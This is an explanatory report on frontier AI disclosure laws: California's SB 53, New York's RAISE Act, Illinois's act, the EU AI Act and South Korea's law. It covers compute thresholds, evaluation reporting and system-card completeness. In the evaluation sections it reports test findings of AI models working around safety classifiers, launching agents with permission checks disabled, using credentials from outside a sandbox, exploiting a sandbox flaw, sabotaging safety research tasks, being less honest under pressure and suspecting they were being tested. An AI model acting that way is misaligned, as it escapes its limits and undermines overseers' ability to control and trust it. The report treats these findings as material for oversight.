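# Reporting, documentation and notice requirements for frontier AI developers

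## What disclosure requirements are and who they cover

Disclosure requirements for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to record, keep, publish or file specified information about them. This includes what a model can do, how its developer tested it, what safeguards it has and what has gone wrong with it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws since 2024. The American laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

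### Why governments ask for information

The case for these laws starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than governments do. A developer sees test results before a model's release, watches its engineers use early versions, and holds logs of what customers do with the product. A government mostly sees the product and whatever the company chose to publish about it, which has often been little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. They averaged 47% for information on risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for their models' effects once in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites these scores as evidence of systemic opacity. The scores are based on reports that the developers submitted before the current publication duties applied, so they measure voluntary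 disclosure.

Legislators who regulate early have little evidence to go on, so their rules may prove useless or address the wrong thing. If they wait for firm evidence, the harm may happen before it arrives. Bommasani and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

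In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave restricted access to a model named Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, this release prompted the Trump White House to explore, for the first time, government review of models before deployment. Officials were therefore working out a review procedure after the capability already existed.

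Disclosure is a comparatively easy answer to the dilemma because much of the information already exists inside the companies, and requiring them to hand it over does not commit a legislature to any view of how dangerous the models are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) should generate evidence for later policy. That only works if someone who receives the filings can read them and act on them.

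### Three instruments

Documentation is a standing description of a model's intended uses, the tests its developer ran, the risks found and the safeguards in place. In the three American states, the main form is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it deploys a frontier model. Documentation helps people decide whether to buy a model, build on it or trust it. Over time, legislators can also use it to judge whether voluntary safety practices are good enough to leave unregulated.

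Notice means telling an authority in advance that something is about to happen, such as a release or a training run that will cross a legal threshold. Its usefulness depends on how much time the authority has to decide whether to examine the model, prepare for it or object. The EU has a limited duty of this kind. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the EU's compute threshold, or once the provider expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. California, New York and Illinois require no notice period before release, and a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model.

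In incident reporting, the developer informs an authority after a model has caused serious harm, escaped control or deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The authority can then decide whether to warn others or step in. A regulator may also learn from enough reports which rule to write next. Bommasani and colleagues value this because the regulator need not guess every kind of harm in advance. They also acknowledge that compliance in other fields can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with some adverse reactions to vaccines.

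A pure disclosure law leaves the decision to release a model with the company and relies, at first, on what the company itself reports. It does not include licensing, audits or liability. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until an authority gives permission. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the company's practices or statements. Liability makes a company pay for harm after a court has found it responsible.

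The report by Bommasani and colleagues responds to that last weakness with the slogan "trust but verify". Developers would explain their own safety practices, because they know the technology best, and other people would be able to check what they say. The report recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and creating a government system for receiving incident reports. It draws on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which held internal documentation of climate risks while governments were still settling their policies. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

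California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A duty to retain an outside evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text, according to CSIS. SB 53 also does not require any state body to test a model, so Ziosi's description of the approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim is better read as a hope for how California will implement the law.

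### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its first threshold at a total of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, meaning individual calculations on whole or decimal numbers. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts earn a reward) and other material modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much computing power, even if it never finishes the run.

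A covered company's duties depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a frontier AI framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of risks from models they use internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with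 weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York and Illinois copied both numbers. New York's first version also required that a model use more than $100 million of computing. The final version follows California's rule instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still attributed the cost test to New York in July 2026, but the amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not contain it.

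The EU AI Act also covers smaller models. All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it places heavier duties on the provider. The provider may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU also counts more kinds of harm, including violations of rights and large-scale manipulation.

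### Why compute and revenue, and what they miss

A duty that applies at or before release needs a trigger that someone can observe by then, such as training compute. Developers estimate compute before training to plan their budgets, whereas evaluation results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. Methods for counting compute are fairly well settled, and data centre operators can in principle check the figure.

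Training compute is a crude measure of danger, though, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that it would once have covered. Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes the relevant compute even harder to count. Training compute also does not measure how many people use the model or for what. The report concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter.

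The EU comes closer to that advice than the states do. Its regulators can also designate a model based on its parameters, training data, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that fall below the numerical thresholds. The state laws give regulators no power to designate a model below 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators foresaw this problem and included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

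The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the heavier duties, but it leaves odd gaps. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic company-size tests, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. California still adopted such a test, but only as a second filter after compute. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and owe only the lighter duties. A company whose sales rose sharply in January could also owe only the lighter duties until the following year.

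Each developer initially calculates for itself whether it meets the threshold for coverage. Earlier AI rules in New York worked that way, and Bommasani and colleagues note the "widespread null compliance" that followed. The new New York and Illinois laws partly address this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. The state publishes a list of those that have filed, so outsiders can at least see which developers are missing.

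### A worked example

For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation gives the operations needed for training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of 6 arises because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models only the active parameters go into the formula.

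Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens. This first stage, pretraining, takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly five times the EU's line and less than half of California's. The developer then spends another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which makes

4.8 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵ = 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's statute now covers the model only because it counts later training. If the developer had annual revenue of $300 million, it would have to produce the basic transparency report and incident reports. At $600 million, it would also have to produce the framework and the risk summaries.

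Pretraining crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations much earlier, after about 8.3 × 10¹² tokens, roughly a fifth of the way through. The developer planned the run, so it could have predicted the crossing before training began. This is why the EU duty to notify also covers models that a provider expects to cross the threshold.

When a total is this close to the threshold, the choice of which operations to count can determine whether the law applies. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers and then learns from them. If it trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for two of every eight operations, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ of the 6 × 10²⁵. A developer that left generation out would report a total of 9.3 × 10²⁵ and conclude that SB 53 did not apply. "Computing for" reinforcement learning is more naturally read as including both steps, but the definition is not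 explicit. For the EU, an annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives two methods of estimating compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

The definition is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. It adds the original training run to any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, it could classify a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model as a frontier developer. Bommasani and colleagues had flagged the need to treat original developers and downstream modifiers differently.

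### How the laws came about

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set reporting requirements for models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. State legislators later borrowed that threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. Their working group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

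New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the amended text matches California's law word for word. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds a yearly independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the definitions are so close that a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois one if it has some activity in Illinois.

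In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

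As of 6 December 2026, no US federal statute imposes comparable disclosure duties on frontier developers. The federal government has mainly tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposal to bar state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, and an executive order that December threatened states with the loss of federal funding. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits that pressure with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop New York or Illinois from legislating. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act, which would turn the states' template into federal law and override the state versions. An executive order issued that month covers early government access to models, but participation is voluntary.

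South Korea has a comparable law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. It requires operators of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. China instead requires providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, under interim measures of 2023. This duty depends on what the service does in public, regardless of its training compute, and in practice it is closer to licensing than to disclosure.

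Most other countries have less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

| Law | Covers | Developers publish or file | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports and critical safety incidents; large developers add a framework and internal-use risk summaries | The public; Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
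| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts from large developers | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report from large developers | The public; the state emergency management agency; the attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
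| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations or on designation | Technical documentation and a training-content summary; notification and serious incidents for systemic-risk models | The AI Office; companies building on the model; the public | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI systems from 10²⁶ operations | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |

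## Documenting a model

Most of what a developer must disclose about a model comes from records it makes months before release. During training and testing, the developer can easily log the number of training operations, the data sources and the settings of each test, but it may struggle to reconstruct them afterwards. Good documentation therefore begins with the training run and ends with a public document at release and a fuller file for regulators.

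### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a short "model card" to each machine-learning model they release. The card would describe the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its accuracy for different groups of people. They had in mind models built for a single task, and gave two examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments.

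A page or two is enough to document a smile detector, but a chatbot reaches its users with filters, standing instructions and tools that change how it behaves, so developers began to publish "system cards" that cover the whole product. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 dealt mostly with dangerous uses and safeguards, while the company withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute and data. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's 2025 cards, blames competition for this shift from a "nutrition facts" label towards safety testing.

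Publication was voluntary, and developers did it inconsistently in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. In SB 53, passed that autumn, the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

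### What to record during training

The first record to keep is a running count of compute, with separate figures for pretraining and for each of the two steps of reinforcement learning. Given only a single total, a regulator who counts those steps differently could not check the developer's figure.

The EU AI Act requires the most complete training record. Its Annex XI requires providers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. They must also describe where the training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they checked it for biased or unsuitable material. The record must include the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office can use the compute figure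 to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and the data record to investigate complaints about how a provider obtained its training data.

SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. A separate California law, which xAI has challenged in court, covers training data. Developers publish little voluntarily. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists all four details as undisclosed for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

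Two other records matter mainly to people who read the test results. Developers save many snapshots of a model as it trains and test several of them, so each snapshot needs a permanent label. Developers should also record any test questions that appear in the training data, because a model trained on the answers will score too high, and nobody can correct for that without knowing which questions leaked.

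### What to record from evaluations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable.) Human experts averaged 0.221 on the test and the previous Mythos model scored 0.59, so Mythos 5.1 is far above the experts on these questions and about level with its predecessor. The score means very little without these comparisons. A human baseline is expensive to collect, but a legislator needs one to tell whether 0.58 is alarming.

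The reader also needs to know which version the developer tested. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is the right choice for finding the upper limit of a model's ability, but measuring how often the public product refuses requires testing the finished model with its safeguards on. Outside testers may see yet another version. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of Anthropic's November 2026 model that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

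Scores also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out the model's abilities. This includes how long the model has to think, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. When Anthropic updated its virology test to support the thinking settings of newer models, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its risk judgment, which seems fair, but they would have changed the choice of someone picking the model with the higher score. More effort does not always improve results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one test at "high" effort, not "max" as first reported.

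Comparisons between companies need even more care. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a cybersecurity test beside 61% for an OpenAI model. A note under the table explains that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so they shouldn't be used to rank the two models. A journalist who copies the numbers without the note will probably rank them anyway.

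#### Sample size and the rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a model through 300 independent trials and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model that fails one time in a hundred would therefore still pass this test without a single failure about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually turn this around and ask for the highest failure rate that the result cannot rule out at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

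p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three". With 300 clean trials the upper limit is 1%, and over a million uses a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

Rare failures matter in practice. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a 300-trial test would have about a 3% chance of showing even one case. A model card that reported only "no failures observed" after such a test would be accurate but would make most readers too confident.

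The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and often they are not. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only as much information as 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 10%. A developer should therefore report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

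When failures do occur, the same arithmetic helps readers judge which differences between models could be chance. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval around 3.1% runs from roughly 2.3% to 4%. Mythos 5.2 therefore clearly improved on Mythos 5.1, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. These figures don't estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary work, because most of the scenarios had no solution except escaping.

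#### Judgment, thresholds and suspicion

When an evaluation relies on only a few people, publishing each person's score is much more useful than publishing an average. Anthropic did this after asking experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Two of the chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. An average of those ratings would not have matched any of the three experts' opinions.

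Uncertainty matters most when a result is close to a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88 times for the period of the 5.2 release, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody could be confident the true figure is below 2. He is right about the statistics, but whether to treat a threshold as crossed when the interval merely includes it is a policy question. A company should settle that question in its framework before it has the results.

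He also complains that Anthropic does not explain what biology result would have triggered its next threshold. Anthropic does give a figure in advance for some tests. For example, it treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But the final judgment about weapons combines many tests and interviews, so an outsider cannot reproduce it from the scores.

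Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that both versions of the 5.2 model voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer should report how often the suspicion appeared in each test and whether the model behaved better in those runs. A low failure rate in those runs is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the task is real.

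Researchers have started to turn this advice into standards. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It covers the threat a test represents, the test's construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results. SB 53 has no similar checklist and requires only a summary of the results, without sample sizes, model versions or error bars. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists testing disclosure among the requirements that legislators dropped between the vetoed SB 1047 and the final law.

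### What to publish at release

Every frontier developer has to include seven items in its California transparency report:

1. the developer's website
2. a way for a person to communicate with the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use

People who have found a fault or suffered harm need the website and contact route to know whom to tell. Prospective customers need the date, languages and output types to judge whether the model suits the job. The languages also matter for safety, since a model tested mainly in English may refuse harmful requests less reliably in Tamil. Companies that build on the model need the intended uses and restrictions to check whether their product is allowed. After an accident, those two items also help to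 show whether anyone ignored a warning.

A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its frontier AI framework. A hospital or bank can use these summaries to decide how much access to give the model, and officials can use them to decide whether to request further review. Knowing how much outside evaluators were involved helps both groups judge how far to rely on the rest.

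In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the public summary of training content that the EU requires even from open-source providers. The provider states which broad kinds of data it used, including public datasets, licensed data, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, and names the main datasets. For scraped material, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. The main readers are authors and publishers deciding whether to assert their copyright. The summary will help a large newspaper more than a novelist whose work is on a small site outside the top 10%. The template's bands for reporting the amount of data are also very wide. For text, the highest band begins at 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that trained on 11 trillion ticks the same box as one that trained on 40 trillion.

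### One card checked against the California list

SB 53 lets a developer meet its transparency report requirement with a larger document, such as a system card. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long and refers to a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

| SB 53 item | What the card contains | Result |
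|---|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com on the cover | Clear |
| Contact route | A link to the support page | Clear |
| Release date | The date on the cover; no separate entry in the introduction | A reader has to infer it |
| Languages | A statement that the model is multilingual and that quality varies; scores on two multilingual tests | No list in the introduction |
| Output types | Text only | Clear |
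| Intended uses | General access for Fable, vetted users for Mythos; no entry under this name in the table of contents | A reader has to piece it together |
| Restrictions | A link to the usage policy; a description of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards | Partly by link |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | Tests on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks | Detailed |
| Results | Scores, and a judgment against each main threshold | Detailed |
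| Outside evaluators | A statement that Anthropic ran most evaluations itself; named partners for particular tests | Clear, though without an overall count |
| Other steps under the framework | A list of safeguards; links to the framework and a separate risk report | Partly by link |

Anthropic does best on the hard items. It devotes dozens of pages to risk assessments and reports several unfavorable results, including that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The gaps are in items that are easy to fill in, most clearly intended uses. The product page for the next model, Fable 5.2, lists uses including coding, scientific research and financial analysis, and copying such a list into the card would close that gap.

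Whether these links satisfy the statute is a minor legal question that no court has had to decide. The statute requires a report "containing" the listed items, or a larger document that includes them. A usage policy on another page is arguably outside that document, and the company can change it after release without changing the card. A developer could avoid the question by pasting a dated copy of the policy into the card.

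Cards can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released the 5.2 models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and judged in their card that the threshold for accelerating AI research had not been met. The next day, according to Mowshowitz, the company updated the registration document for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements may be consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress, but the company still gave investors information that was missing from the card. SB 53 expressly requires a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but it does not expressly require a developer to update the old report when it changes its mind about risk.

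### What to hold for regulators and for companies that build on the model

Under the EU AI Act, the public sees only a small part of the documentation. The provider must keep the Annex XI file up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. For a model with systemic risk, the file must also describe the evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave), how the provider adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together. The AI Office can use the file to decide whether to accept the provider's account, ask for more information or test the model itself.

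Annex XII lists information for companies that build the model into their own products. It includes the acceptable-use policy, the model's architecture and size, the software it works with, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A firm making a tool to screen job applicants, for example, needs this information to decide whether the model is capable of the task and to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect trade secrets.

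The two annexes overlap, so the EU's voluntary code of practice combines them in a single Model Documentation Form. The form indicates whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories promise to keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market and to answer downstream companies' requests, normally within 14 days. For systemic-risk models, the code's safety chapter also requires a separate model report to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to establish a failure rate, but they let an official who can't run the tests see the questions and judge whether the grader marked the answers sensibly.

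The AI Office can demand such files, but the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

California requires no equivalent file. A developer must keep for five years any information that it redacts from a published document, but this duty does not cover details that it never wrote into the document. A sensible developer will keep its evaluation logs anyway, because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith, and the logs are the best evidence that they were.

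### How complete the documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measurement of what developers disclose. For the 2025 edition, published that December, Alexander Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people used the models after release, and the effects of that use.

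Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The spread between companies is more informative, because IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. However, IBM does not compete at the frontier and probably loses less competitive advantage by disclosing. Like the 2024 scores, these scores predate SB 53's duties.

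In *AI Transparency Atlas*, also from December 2025, Akhmadillo Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models against 23 weighted topics. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, and most other providers fell below 60%. xAI came near the top of the Atlas but at the bottom of the Index. The Atlas scores a model's documents and gives heavy weight to safety topics, while the Index covers the whole business, from data suppliers to effects on users, so a legislator who quotes either score should say what it measures.

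A complete system card can still give an unfair picture of a model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private test systems, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The card included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula's researchers objected that it appeared beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those companies did about comparisons with competitors and about test questions in the training data.

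### Length, boilerplate and fixed fields

Critics of disclosure laws expect the documents to grow longer and less useful, as privacy policies did. In the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of system cards reports skipping parts of the 319-page system card for those models, so a state emergency official will have to skip parts too. Much of the text also repeats from one release to the next. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the description of training in the 5.2 card and those in earlier cards.

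Fixed fields would help with most of this. Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information about use appeared under 97 different labels. Officials have to read a great deal to compare models documented in such different ways. A form with the same boxes in the same order would make omissions easy to spot, and a box for the number of trials would show that a "0% failure rate" came from 40 runs. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise call for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence can be compared and reviewed.

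The case against forms is that developers will report only what the forms require, and that the forms will become outdated. A form designed in 2023 would probably have had no field for a model's suspicion that it was being tested. Some of the most valuable passages in recent cards contain information that nobody had asked for. In the 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic volunteered that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached.

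Regulators can have both a standard form and a narrative if the form comes first and the narrative follows. In two or three pages, the form could cover SB 53's eleven items and give one line to each main safety test, listing the model version, elicitation method, number of trials, uncertainty interval, human baseline and how often the model seemed to suspect it was being tested. A developer that kept proper records already has these figures, so completing the form would take little extra work. California could not require the form under SB 53 as it stands, because the law only encourages developers to go beyond its list. The EU is closer to having such a form, since its Model Documentation Form already sets the fields for training and distribution. The AI Office could add a page for test results when it next revises the code.

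## Reporting on safety plans and on models used inside the company

A system card describes one model at one point in time. A large developer's safety plan (which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework") and its summaries of internal model use cover much of what the company does between releases.

### What a framework must describe

The California Legislature listed ten topics. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

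1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
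6. updating the framework, including when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

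The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A company could cover the fifth by writing that it uses outside testers when it chooses to.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", and the 30 days seem to run from the change. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule the next day and give its reasons weeks later. Journalists and legislators would still end up with both versions and the company's explanation.

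The developer must also follow its own plan. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety policy mostly risked damage to its reputation. Now California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company that faces fines for breaking its plan, but not for having a weak one, has a reason to promise little. Two published policies show what such promises can look like. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with "High" capability. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports by outsiders. Mowshowitz quotes that phrase in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and concludes that the policy is a plan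 of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

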